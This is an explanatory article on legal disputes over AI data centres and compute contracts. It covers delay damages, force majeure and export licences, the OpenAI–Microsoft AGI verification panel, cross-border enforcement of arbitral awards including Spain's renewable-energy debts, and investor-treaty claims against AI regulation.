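Most construction and capacity contracts fix the compensation for delay in advance as a daily or weekly sum, known as liquidated damages. The customer does not have to prove its loss, but usually cannot claim more if its loss is larger. Tenants of AI data centres have begun asking for more than $5 million a day, up from about $1 million earlier in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Penalty Clauses Surged to $5M a Day* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. EconoTimes' *Data Center Tenants Seek Daily Penalties for Late Power, Facility Delivery* (2026) cautions that these are requests, not confirmed contract terms.

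A tribunal may refuse to enforce an extreme sum that the contract sets as damages for breach. Under English law since 2015, the sum must not be out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in getting what it was promised. French law lets a judge reduce an obviously excessive sum or increase an obviously inadequate one.

Contracts often contain a separate change-of-law clause, which gives the supplier more time or money if new legislation makes the work slower or more expensive. The clause may not help a supplier whose government refuses a licence under rules that already existed when the parties signed.

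An emergency arbitrator can make far-reaching orders. KluwerArbitration's *ITA Arbitration Report* (2026) summarises a US dispute over a mattress business in which an emergency arbitrator barred the respondents from soliciting the claimant's dealers for two years. A hosting customer that expects its provider to remove its servers could seek a similar order requiring the provider to leave them in place.

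Tribunals can also order a party to perform its contract. Arbitrators applying English or US law generally prefer to award money, while many European legal systems treat performance as a normal remedy. White & Case also describes an arbitration over a new data centre in Guam, in which the tribunal reinstated the chief executive of the joint venture's majority owner and ordered the parties to work in good faith on the building's faults so that it could pass inspection. In the compute contract case, arbitrators could order the supplier to apply for the licence again.

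### The compute contract case in figures

In the compute contract case, the developer was to pay $1.2 billion a year for 100 megawatts, and the capacity arrived six months late. Suppose the contract sets delay damages at $1 million a day after a grace period of 30 days, up to 10% of the annual price, and allows no other remedy for delay. Counting each month as 30 days, the calculation is:

- days that count: 180 − 30 = 150
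- damages before the cap: 150 × $1 million = $150 million
- cap: 10% × $1.2 billion = $120 million
- damages payable: $120 million

The supplier reaches the cap on the 150th day of delay, so it owes nothing more under this clause for the last month. A careful developer would therefore ask for a right to terminate once the supplier reaches the cap.

The $120 million payment may be far from the actual loss. If the developer rents the same capacity elsewhere for six months at 30% above the contract price, it pays $780 million instead of $600 million, and the payment covers two-thirds of the $180 million loss. If it finds a replacement at 5% more, it loses $30 million but still receives $120 million.

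If the daily rate were $5 million and the cap stayed the same, the developer would still get $120 million for a 150-day delay, but the supplier would reach the cap after 24 chargeable days instead of 120. Without the cap, the total would be $750 million, which is more than the price of the missing capacity and might invite a challenge.

The supplier also loses income while the hall stands empty. Financier Worldwide cites an estimate that a 60-megawatt AI site loses about $14.2 million in revenue for each month of delay, and that a six-month delay can cut a project's returns by nearly half. The supplier therefore has a strong incentive to argue that it owes nothing because the government caused the delay.

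### Does the refused licence excuse the supplier?

Whether a refused export licence excuses a supplier's delay depends mainly on the contract. A broad force majeure clause might excuse delay caused by any event beyond a party's reasonable control, including an act of government. A narrow clause might make the supplier responsible for obtaining every export licence, and excuse the supplier only if a licence is refused because of a law passed after signing.

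| Wording and facts | Days that count | Delay damages |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: the refusal caused the whole delay | 0 | $0 |
| Broad: the supplier applied two months late, and this caused two of the six months | 60 − 30 = 30 | $30 million |
| Narrow: the government applied rules that existed at signing | 150 | $120 million, after the cap |
| Narrow: the government applied a new law | 0 | $0 |

Under the broad clause, the developer would focus on the supplier's conduct and ask for the licence application, the correspondence with officials and any warning the supplier received. Many clauses also require prompt notice of the event, so a supplier that gave no notice for two months in the hope of a licence may lose some or all of its defence.

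The parties might also argue about substitutes, such as a slower chip that the government would have allowed. In *RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024), US sanctions threatened to delay payments in dollars, and the customer offered to pay in euros and cover the exchange costs. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse the euros and still rely on force majeure, because a duty to make reasonable efforts did not require it to accept something different from what the contract promised. Under English law, the supplier probably would not have to offer slower chips unless the contract provided for them, and the developer would not have to take them.

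It is less clear how foreseeable a refusal must be before the supplier bears the risk. The ICC's 2020 model force majeure clause presumes that trade restrictions and acts of public authorities are beyond a party's control and were not reasonably foreseeable, but the other side can prove otherwise. The United States has repeatedly tightened or rewritten its controls on AI chips since 2022, so a developer could plausibly argue that any chip supplier should have expected further restrictions. The supplier would reply that a general risk of new controls didn't mean it should have expected this particular refusal. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model clause also lets either side end the contract if the impediment lasts more than 120 days, which the supplier may want to do if prices have risen.

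A Chinese court may disregard all of this wording. In October 2022 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, hired a Singapore carrier to ship Hikvision's equipment to Panama. Hikvision was on a US export-control list, and the carrier worried about breaking US rules. It sent the cargo back to Shanghai, relying on a clause that allowed it to return goods if there were risks or adverse consequences. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the Shanghai Maritime Court held the carrier liable although the contract chose Singapore law. Under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, complying with foreign export controls aimed at a Chinese company did not excuse the breach.

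The court awarded the full value of the goods, 4.99 million yuan (about $700,000), plus interest, and nobody appealed. China's Supreme People's Court published the case as a model in June 2026. Model cases do not bind lower courts but are generally followed by them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions*.

An arbitration clause may not keep such a dispute out of the Chinese courts either. Morrison Foerster also reports that in November 2024 another maritime court, in Nanjing, accepted a sanctions dispute even though the contract provided for arbitration in Singapore. A chip supplier with assets in China could therefore win under the broad clause in Singapore and still face a claim from a Chinese customer in Shanghai.

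### When the contracts do not match

The supplier in the compute contract case has to buy its chips from someone. Suppose its purchase contract contains the broad force majeure clause, while its contract with the developer contains the narrow one. The chip seller then owes the supplier nothing, and the supplier owes the developer $120 million. Both results are correct, because the supplier promised the developer more than it had secured from the chip seller.

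Different tribunals can reach different results even on identical clauses. Several customers brought arbitrations against the US gas exporter Venture Global over a long delay in starting commercial operations at its Louisiana plant, which the company blamed on equipment and power problems. An ICC tribunal found that the company had acted as a "reasonable and prudent operator" and had not breached its contract with Repsol, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venture Global gets arbitrator’s nod in Repsol dispute* (2026). Shell had also lost its case in August 2025, but BP won on liability that October. The split may reflect differences in the contracts and evidence. Still, a supplier that sells capacity from one late data centre to three AI companies could win against two of them and lose to the third.

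Arbitration rules allow related disputes to be heard together through joinder, which adds a party to an existing case, or consolidation, which merges separate cases. Both depend on the parties' consent, which they can give in advance by choosing rules that allow it. Institutions typically allow consolidation if everyone agrees or if all the claims fall under the same arbitration agreement. If the claims arise under different agreements, the ICC has traditionally required that the parties and legal relationship be the same and that the arbitration clauses be compatible. The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre can merge cases between different parties if the cases share a question of law or fact and arise from a related series of transactions.

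In the compute contract case, the chip seller has a contract with the supplier but none with the developer. Under the ICC's traditional test, the two disputes would therefore stay separate unless all three companies agreed to combine them. Hong Kong's rules might allow consolidation, but only if both contracts used those rules and their clauses were compatible. If one contract required three arbitrators in Singapore and the other a single arbitrator in New York, no tribunal could comply with both.

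The construction contract may follow another timetable. Many international projects use model contracts from FIDIC, the federation of consulting engineers. Under these forms, as White & Case explains, a dispute first goes to a standing board of neutral experts. The board's decision binds the parties provisionally and becomes final unless one of them objects within 28 days. After an objection, the parties must try to settle before going to arbitration, normally under ICC rules. The dispute with the builder could therefore still be before the board when the developer's case against the supplier reaches a hearing. The FIDIC forms allow joinder clauses, but the parties have to add these themselves.

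Bringing everyone into one case can make it harder to appoint the tribunal, because each side normally nominates an arbitrator and three companies may have three different interests. In the *Dutco* case of 1992, France's highest civil court set aside an award because two respondents had been made to choose an arbitrator jointly while the claimant chose its own. Leading institutions now avoid this by appointing the whole tribunal themselves if the parties on one side cannot agree on an arbitrator.

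The companies can best prevent these problems before signing, by making one dispute agreement that covers every contract, with the same seat, rules and method of appointment, and with advance consent to joinder. They should also align their force majeure clauses, notice periods and caps, or at least know where they differ. But a chip maker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to give up its standard terms, and a landlord may insist on the local courts. The supplier must then decide whether to raise its price to cover the risk of mismatched terms or take that risk itself.

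### The panel that was to verify AGI

Companies can also use expert determination for much larger questions than whether a system passes an acceptance test. The best-known AI example concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI and Microsoft had tied their business terms to AGI since 2019, when OpenAI described the technology it was licensing as "pre-AGI".

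OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This test is difficult to apply in a contract. According to documents reported by The Information, a later agreement instead said OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) traces these changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

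In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI sooner.

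This was expert determination, or something very close to it, with a lot of money at stake. As The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out, the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" months earlier.

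The arrangement did not last long. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the definition and process had not changed (OpenAI, 2026), but two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive.

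Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are clearly right about the payments, which no longer depend on any finding by the panel. In April, OpenAI mentioned neither the panel nor the rights to research methods that also depended on it. The panel may therefore still be in the agreement, but the main financial reason for having it has gone.

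### Which technical questions suit an expert panel?

An expert can settle a technical question if the contract specifies the system, the test and the passing result. The terms should be precise enough that neither side can change the answer by choosing a convenient moment or method, and that two competent engineers would reach the same answer from the same records. For example, an acceptance test for a data hall might require 100 megawatts of power for 72 hours, with no server above a stated temperature.

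The charter's definition of AGI fails this test. The panel would have to decide which work counts, whether "most" refers to jobs or wages, and which humans the system must outperform. These decisions would largely determine the answer, so the panel would in effect be writing the contract. The reported $100 billion threshold was clearer, but it concerned the ability to generate profits, so the panel would have had to forecast OpenAI's business.

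The October 2025 agreement also contained a more suitable threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would face limits on computing power. Engineers can estimate the computing power used to train a model from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The parties could still disagree about whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data, but a contract can settle this in advance.

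A measurement written into a contract can be precise and still track the wrong thing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. Suppose the developers signed a contract that measured this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. An expert could calculate it exactly on a fixed set of documents. But a developer that knew the documents could train on them, and a model might become better at planning or using tools with little change in its score.

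The experts also need access to the system and independence from both companies. This is harder to arrange for an unreleased AI model than for a cooling plant, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for, or hold shares in, the companies that make them. The contract should therefore name the experts or an institution to appoint them, and require the developer to give the experts the same version of the model that it uses itself.

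If a contract refers the wrong question to an expert, the parties may have to accept the answer, because courts rarely correct it. Under English law, an honest mistake generally stands if the expert answered the question set in the contract, unless the contract allows a review for obvious errors. Companies can limit this risk by asking the expert only for a measurement, such as the date on which a data hall passed its test, and leaving the arbitrators to decide who owes what.

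## Enforcing an award or a judgment abroad

Arbitrators decide who owes what, but they cannot collect the money. If the loser does not pay, the winner has to seek enforcement from a court in a country where the loser has property.

An award binds the parties once the arbitrators issue it. Recognition comes later, when a court in another country accepts that the award is binding there too. In execution, court officers take the loser's property, for example by seizing a bank balance or selling a building. Compliance means the loser does what the award requires, whether or not a court has forced it to. Even after courts in several countries have recognised an award, the creditor may still have received nothing.

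### The New York Convention

The 1958 New York Convention has 172 parties, according to the online list *Contracting States*. Their courts must recognise and enforce awards from other countries, and must send parties to arbitration if they agreed to it. Libya, Namibia and Yemen had not joined by September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, cannot join because the convention is open only to UN members and a few other categories of state. Its courts can still recognise foreign awards under Taiwan's own arbitration statute.

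The creditor takes the award, the arbitration agreement and any necessary translations to a court where the debtor has assets. The court may not impose much heavier conditions or fees than it does for domestic awards, and it does not rehear the dispute. Under Article V, it may refuse enforcement if the debtor proves that a party lacked capacity or the agreement was invalid, that the debtor had no proper chance to present its case, that the award decides matters outside the arbitration, or that the tribunal or procedure was irregular. If only part of the award decides outside matters, the court may enforce the rest. These four grounds also let a court at the seat set an award aside under the Model Law. Article V adds a fifth, that the award is not yet binding or that a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it. The court may also refuse if its own country's law does not allow the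 dispute to be arbitrated or if enforcement would violate that country's public policy, even if the debtor raises neither objection.

A foreign court's refusal to enforce an award has a more limited effect than a ruling at the seat setting it aside, because the creditor can still try again in another country. An award that has been set aside at the seat is much harder to enforce. However, Article V provides only that a court "may" refuse enforcement, and French courts have enforced several such awards.

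Many states apply the convention only to awards from other member states, and some apply it only to disputes that their own law treats as commercial. China, India and the United States have made both reservations. China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts in 1987 that "commercial" does not cover disputes between foreign investors and a host government. An award in the compute contract case would qualify in China, but an investor's award against a state might not.

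### Arbitrability and public policy

Each enforcing court applies its own law on which disputes can be arbitrated, so a court elsewhere can refuse to enforce an award that is valid at the seat of arbitration. For example, a 2020 Russian statute lets Russian companies under foreign sanctions bring disputes to Russian courts, despite a clause requiring arbitration abroad, if the sanctions obstruct their access to justice there. A foreign award against such a company may therefore be hard to enforce in Russia.

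Debtors often invoke public policy, but most courts read it narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA* (1974), an American contractor had abandoned a paper mill in Egypt around the 1967 war. Egypt had broken off relations with the United States, and a US agency had withdrawn its funding. The contractor argued that enforcing an award against it would offend US public policy. A federal appeals court enforced the award, holding that the defence protects only a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice", not its current foreign policy.

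The ruling would help the developer in the compute contract case if the supplier had assets in the United States. A damages award does not require anyone to export a chip, so a court can enforce it without undermining the refusal of the export licence. But the supplier could obey an order to deliver the chips only by breaking export law.

EU courts treat some economic legislation as part of public policy. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss* (1999) that national courts must refuse an award that breaches EU competition law if they would refuse one that breaches domestic public policy. A European court might treat the bans in the EU's AI Act the same way and refuse to enforce an award that requires a company to keep supplying a prohibited system.

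Fraud can also defeat an award of any size. In 2023 an English judge found that a company had used bribery, false evidence and Nigeria's confidential legal documents to obtain an award against Nigeria worth about $11 billion with interest. Nigeria could challenge the award directly in the English courts because the arbitration had its seat in London.

### ICSID awards

ICSID awards are enforced under the ICSID Convention, so the grounds for refusal in Article V of the New York Convention do not apply. Article 53 of the ICSID Convention makes an award binding on the parties and bars them from appealing or using any remedy outside the convention. A party can ask an ICSID committee to annul the award on a few grounds, such as that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers. National courts cannot set the award aside, and the convention gives them no public-policy ground for refusing to enforce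 it.

Article 54 requires every member state to recognise the award and enforce its "pecuniary obligations", meaning the money it awards, as if it were a final judgment of that state's own courts. The US statute that implements this duty also covers only pecuniary obligations, as *BayWa v. Spain, Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), from the United States District Court for the District of Columbia, explains. If a tribunal ordered a state to restore a data centre's operating licence, the investor could not rely on Article 54 to have foreign courts enforce that part of the award.

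Article 55 of the ICSID Convention preserves each country's law on the immunity of state property from execution. Under the Convention, it is therefore much easier to obtain a local judgment against a state than to seize its property.

### Court judgments and the Hague Conventions

No treaty on enforcing court judgments abroad is equivalent to the New York Convention on arbitral awards. The closest come from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border private disputes.

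The *Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005) covers judgments from a court that the parties chose as the only one to hear their disputes. By March 2026, it bound 38 states and the EU, according to the *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026). Singapore and the UK are members, while China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. The convention excludes employment contracts and agreements with consumers, so it would not help with most chatbot users' claims.

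The 2019 Hague Convention covers more kinds of judgment. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) notes that the convention extends to consumer and employment contracts, clauses that let one or both parties sue elsewhere, and many cases with no jurisdiction clause. The law firm Stephens Scown lists the main exclusions as insolvency, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and some competition claims, and several of these subjects matter for AI.

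The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention has 33 contracting parties, according to HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement* (2025), but 27 are the EU and its member states other than Denmark. The others are Albania, Andorra, Montenegro, Ukraine, the UK and Uruguay. The United States signed in 2022, but *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, shows no US ratification.

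Even full membership of the 2019 Convention would not solve the problem in the agent incident case if the victims won in their own courts and then asked a court in the seller's country to enforce the judgment. In cases outside contract, the Convention covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The victims lost money because payments failed, and the seller may have acted entirely at home. Unless the seller had accepted the foreign court's jurisdiction or had a suitable branch there, the victims would have to rely on ordinary national law to enforce the judgment, or sue in the seller's country from the start.

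Many countries enforce foreign judgments without a treaty. Most US states have statutes for foreign money judgments, and Chinese courts have recognised some US judgments since 2017 on the basis of reciprocity. But the rules differ from place to place, so companies find it harder to predict the result when they sign a contract.

### When the debtor is a state

State immunity takes two forms. Immunity from suit prevents a foreign court from hearing a case against a state, while immunity from execution protects the state's property from seizure after it has lost. A state can waive one without waiving the other. In 2023, the High Court of Australia held that Spain had waived its immunity from the recognition and enforcement of ICSID awards by joining the ICSID Convention, but not its immunity from execution. The judges used "enforcement" to mean turning an award into an Australian judgment.

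Foreign states are generally immune from civil suits in the United States. One exception covers suits to confirm an award under an arbitration agreement that the state made with, or for the benefit of, a private party (United States' *Kingdom of Spain v Blasket Renewable Investments LLC et al* (2026)). In 2025, the US Supreme Court removed one obstacle to such suits when it ruled for the investor Devas.

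Execution against a state is harder because creditors can normally seize only property that the state uses for commercial purposes. They cannot seize embassies, warships or most central-bank reserves. A state-owned company may have plenty of commercial property, but the law usually treats the company as separate from the state. A government that owns a large AI data centre through an independent company could therefore owe money under an award while creditors remained unable to seize its most valuable computing assets.

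### Spain's unpaid awards

Spain introduced generous payments for renewable energy in 2007 and repealed the scheme in 2013 and 2014. Foreign investors brought dozens of claims, many under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Spain lost nearly thirty of them. According to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026), 27 awards worth €1.75 billion were still unpaid in October 2026.

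Sánchez de la Cruz's *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (2026) reports that the total bill had reached €2.367 billion, including interest, legal costs and other items. If the two figures cover the same awards, these extras come to about €617 million, roughly a quarter of the bill. Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) puts the enforceable debt at only about €935 million, presumably because creditors have not obtained court judgments for every award.

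#### The European Union's objection

The EU has two objections to these awards. In *Komstroy* (2021), its Court of Justice applied the reasoning of *Achmea* to the Energy Charter Treaty, so an investor from one EU country cannot use the treaty to bring a claim in arbitration against another EU country. The European Commission also argues that compensation for a withdrawn subsidy can be a new subsidy, which a government may not pay without the Commission's approval.

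In March 2025 the Commission applied its subsidy argument to the investor Antin's award, which was €101 million plus interest and a contribution to costs, according to the decision on EUR-Lex. The Commission found that the award was unlawful state aid. EU law therefore forbids Spain to pay an award that the ICSID convention obliges it to pay.

The subsidy argument may be weakening. Lexxion's *Compensation for Non-payment of State Aid Can Constitute State Aid* explains that the EU's General Court upheld it in October 2024 in *Micula*, a case about an award against Romania. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to annul the part of the Commission's decision that treated the compensation as state aid. He distinguished giving a company an advantage from repairing harm that the state had caused.

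The opinion does not bind the Court. Even if the judges follow it, courts inside the EU could still refuse to enforce awards to EU investors because the objection in *Komstroy* would remain. Sánchez de la Cruz, writing for a news site critical of the Spanish government, overstates the opinion's effect by presenting it as the collapse of Spain's main excuse.

#### The courts outside Europe

Spain's arguments have largely blocked enforcement within the EU but failed elsewhere, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In the *NextEra* case (2024), Spain told a US appeals court that it had never offered to arbitrate with EU investors. The court held that immunity depends on whether an arbitration agreement exists, not on which disputes it covers. In *Enforcement of foreign arbitral awards in the post NextEra era*, Bowker writes that since that ruling, enforcement of ICSID awards in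 the federal trial court in Washington has been "virtually automatic".

The US government urged the Supreme Court not to take Spain's appeal, and on 29 June 2026 the Court declined to hear it, according to *K&S Obtains Supreme Court Victory in Renewable Energy Arbitration Enforcement Dispute* (2026) by King & Spalding, which represents a creditor in the case. The refusal leaves the *NextEra* ruling in place but does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it. Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that Spain plans to keep contesting the matter using issues that the US government raised.

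By October, US courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain, and the latest four had added €98.1 million to the debt (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026). The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Spain in August 2025, according to the creditors' *Supplemental Brief for Respondents* (2025). In Singapore, a court rejected Spain's immunity argument in February 2026 in a case over NextEra's €290 million award (Hanson, *Singapore Court Upholds €290M NextEra Award Against Spain*, 2026), and Spain lost again in October.

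#### What the creditors have collected

These rulings have produced little money so far. In 2025 Spain paid €23.5 million on an award won by the Japanese engineering company JGC and then held by the US fund Blasket Renewable Investments. Compass Lexecon (2025), whose economists gave evidence for JGC, calls this the first payment over the renewable energy cuts. The payment equals about 1% of Spain's current bill.

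Before the 2026 football World Cup, creditors looking for Spanish assets also registered a US judgment in the places where matches would be played (Economía Digital's *Los acreedores de laudos renovables registran una sentencia contra España*, 2026). But a US court found that the Spanish football federation controls its own budget, and the federation's assets were not seized (Economía Digital's *Guerra judicial por las renovables*, 2026).

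In Belgium, Blasket obtained the seizure of fees that Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, owed to Enaire, Spain's air-traffic body. *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago* (Ponce de León, 2026) reports that a Belgian court lifted the seizure in October. The sum was €75.7 million, more than three times what Spain paid in 2025, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026). El Español reported in the same month that the United States had opened the way to seizing €135 million from Spain, so creditors may have more success there.

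The creditors are fighting a rich state with property all over the world, and its debt keeps growing with interest. An AI company could have more trouble collecting an award against a state that is poorer or has few commercial assets abroad.

### Collecting in the compute contract case

Suppose the arbitrators in Singapore apply the narrow force majeure clause and award the developer the capped $120 million, but the supplier does not pay. The supplier has a data hall in one country, bank deposits in another and undelivered chips in the country that refused the export licence. One of the developer's main shareholders is under sanctions in the country where the supplier has its deposits, and those sanctions extend to companies the shareholder controls.

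| Asset | Value | Obstacle | Available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | $500 million | Lenders hold a mortgage for $460 million | $40 million |
| Bank deposits | $50 million | Payment to the developer needs a sanctions licence | $0 |
| Chips | $60 million | A court can sell them only to a permitted buyer, at a 25% discount | $45 million |

The developer can collect $85 million, or about 71% of the award. If it obtains the sanctions licence, it can collect the remaining $35 million from the bank deposits. But if the hall sells for $450 million, 10% less than expected, the lenders take all of it and the developer has only $45 million until the licence arrives.

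Sanctions do not always prevent a court from recognising an award. In 2011, a US appeals court confirmed an award to Iran's defence ministry against Cubic, an American defence contractor, despite sanctions on Iran. The judges reasoned that confirming the award was different from paying it, which could require a government licence. Iran did not collect the money, because courts allowed people with terrorism judgments against Iran to attach it. EU law is stricter for some debts. EU sanctions on Russia forbid companies to satisfy many Russian claims over contracts that the sanctions affected, even if a tribunal has upheld the claim.

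If the arbitrators instead ordered the supplier to deliver the chips, a court in the exporting country would almost certainly refuse to enforce the order while there is no export licence. A court elsewhere might recognise the order and fine the supplier for disobeying it, but the chips would still be in the exporting country. Most tribunals would avoid this problem by awarding money.

A supplier that wins may also need the award recognised. If the broad clause excuses its delay, the supplier could ask a Chinese court to recognise the award as a defence to a second claim in China. The Shanghai ruling over Hikvision's cargo suggests that the court might refuse on public-policy grounds if the award depended on US export controls.

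The developer could avoid most of these problems by asking, before signing, for a guarantee from the supplier's parent company or a standby letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay when the developer presents specified documents. Sanctions could still stop the bank from paying, so its location matters. A supplier building its first data centre may find such security expensive, and would probably add the cost to its price.

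### Is arbitration easier to enforce than litigation?

Companies often choose arbitration because they expect an award to be easier to enforce abroad than a judgment. The treaties support that expectation for many contracts. The New York Convention has more than four times as many parties as the 2005 Hague Convention, and includes China and the United States. As a safeguard, a lower court in China that wants to refuse a foreign award must first refer the question to a higher court, and only the Supreme People's Court can approve the refusal.

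The advantage of an award over a judgment depends on where the assets are. If all of a US supplier's assets are in the United States, a developer with a US judgment can go straight to execution, whereas a court would first need to confirm an award. Within the EU, a judgment from one member state is enforceable in the others without a separate recognition procedure, so a French developer suing a German supplier may do better in court. An award is most useful when the assets are in a country with no judgment treaty, or when neither side knows where they will be.

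Treaty membership is also a poor guide to how often losers pay. In a 2008 survey of corporate lawyers by Queen Mary University of London and PwC, 84% said that the losing side had complied voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their arbitrations. The respondents were reporting on their own cases, though, and the survey is old. Many data-centre companies are also new and heavily indebted. A survey will not count a supplier as refusing to pay if it is willing but has no money, and an enforcement treaty cannot recover money the supplier does not have.

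Companies have reasons to comply besides the threat of seizure. Interest accumulates, lenders may treat an unpaid award as a default, and a supplier that ignores tribunals will struggle to sign its next contract. States face some of the same pressure. The United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences in 2012 after Argentina failed to pay two awards to US companies. The next year, Argentina settled five awards at a discount, largely with government bonds, after its creditors had waited years for payment.

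### Orders to stop, delete or admit

A court can collect money without the loser's help by ordering a bank to transfer it. But many of the remedies that matter most for AI safety require the loser, or someone who physically controls the computers, to act.

A customer trying to stop an AI developer from training a model on its confidential data cannot wait for a final award if the training run could finish in three months. An emergency arbitrator could issue an order in weeks, but many courts apply the New York Convention only to final decisions. Singapore and Hong Kong have statutes that let their courts enforce these orders. If the servers are elsewhere, the customer may need a new injunction from a local court, and the developer could move the training run to another country before the judge decides.

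Compliance with an order to delete a model is hard to prove, because a copy may fit on a few storage drives and inspecting one data centre would not rule out a copy in another. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent, and to confirm the deletion under oath. A regulator can punish a false statement if it discovers one. Arbitrators have no comparable power once their work is finished.

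Inspectors can enter a private laboratory if a local court orders the company to admit them and the police support the order. They are much less likely to get into a state's data centre through a court order. English law, for example, does not allow an injunction against a foreign state without its written consent, and ICSID's enforcement system covers only money. A tribunal could declare that the state must admit the inspectors, but compliance would depend on the state and on pressure from others, including any sanctions the treaty allows.

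The parties can partly solve this by turning the duty into a debt. A developer might deposit $500 million with a bank and agree that a tribunal can release $10 million to the other side for each day it excludes the agreed inspectors, so the deposit would last 50 days. If the developer expected the hidden training run to earn it $2 billion, it might accept the loss. A larger deposit would deter it more, but few companies would agree to deposit billions, and some courts might strike down the daily payment as a penalty.

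A data-centre operator could join the arbitration agreement and promise to suspend the developer's computing capacity within 24 hours of a tribunal's order. Unlike a deposit, this could stop a training run without a foreign court's help, provided that the operator kept its promise and the developer was training the model there. The operator would want protection against a claim for wrongly stopping a very expensive run, so the contract would have to specify who pays if the tribunal later reverses its order.

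## Investor claims against AI regulation

A foreign AI company that objects to a new law can usually challenge it in the country's own courts. If an investment treaty covers the company, it may also be able to claim compensation from the state through arbitration. South Korea's general AI law, for example, came into force on 22 January 2026, as Eftekhar notes. An American company with a business there could argue that the law breached the investment chapter of the US-Korea trade agreement. It would have to give 90 days' notice, and could file only once six months had passed since the events that gave rise to the claim. The arbitrators could award compensation but could not strike down the law.

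The same company could not bring this kind of claim against Germany, France or the UK, because the United States has no treaty with them that offers investors arbitration. It might be able to if it owned its business there through a subsidiary in a third country that has such a treaty with the host country. Tribunals generally accept this if the company sets it up before a dispute is foreseeable.

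### What counts as an investment

Most investment treaties define an investment broadly, often as "every kind of asset", and then give examples, but a few use a closed list of assets. Shares in a local company, a building and the servers inside it usually qualify. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also discusses loans, contracts and regulatory rights as possible investments in a data centre, so lenders might have their own claims.

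The ICSID Convention requires an investment but does not define one. In *Salini v. Morocco* (2001), a case about Italian companies that built a motorway, the tribunal looked for four things:

- a contribution of money or other assets;
- a certain duration;
- risk;
- a contribution to the host state's economic development.

Some later tribunals have treated these requirements as a guide rather than a strict test. Tribunals outside ICSID have tended to drop the fourth, according to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026), a study from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) and the law firm Cooley. The table applies all four to assets that an AI company might own.

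| Asset | Contribution | Duration | Risk | Benefit to the host economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Land, buildings, servers | Many years | Construction, power supply, demand | Taxes, jobs, computing capacity |
| Cloud service with no local office | Little in the host state | Long only if customers sign long contracts | Mostly the ordinary risk of losing customers | Indirect, through customers' work |
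| Body of user data | The cost of collecting and organising it | As long as the company may keep it | New privacy rules, falling value | Weak unless it supports a local service |
| Model weights | The cost of training, mostly spent elsewhere | Often short, because newer models replace old ones | High, but seldom tied to one country | Depends on local use |

A data centre easily qualifies as an investment because it closely resembles the motorway in *Salini*. A cloud service has a much weaker case. Eftekhar (2026) argues in *Subject-Matter Jurisdiction Issues in AI-Related Investment Treaty Cases* that subscription fees are only revenue unless the company reinvests them in the host state. A long contract to automate a government's public services would be more likely to qualify, even if the company did much of the work remotely.

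A claim over user data depends first on whether the company has any property right in it. Tribunals look to the host state's law to decide this, and most legal systems do not let anyone own data as such. European privacy law also gives individuals rights over their personal data. A company can still argue that its collection as a whole is a trade secret or a protected database.

No published award has decided whether data can be an investment, but a pending case against Canada may decide this. In *Einarsson v. Canada*, shareholders of a company that surveyed the seabed for oil and gas accuse the government of disclosing the company's seismic data to others. Eftekhar points out that a Canadian appeal court had already found that copyright protected the data, which should help the claimants. An AI company with a database of chatbot conversations might not have that advantage.

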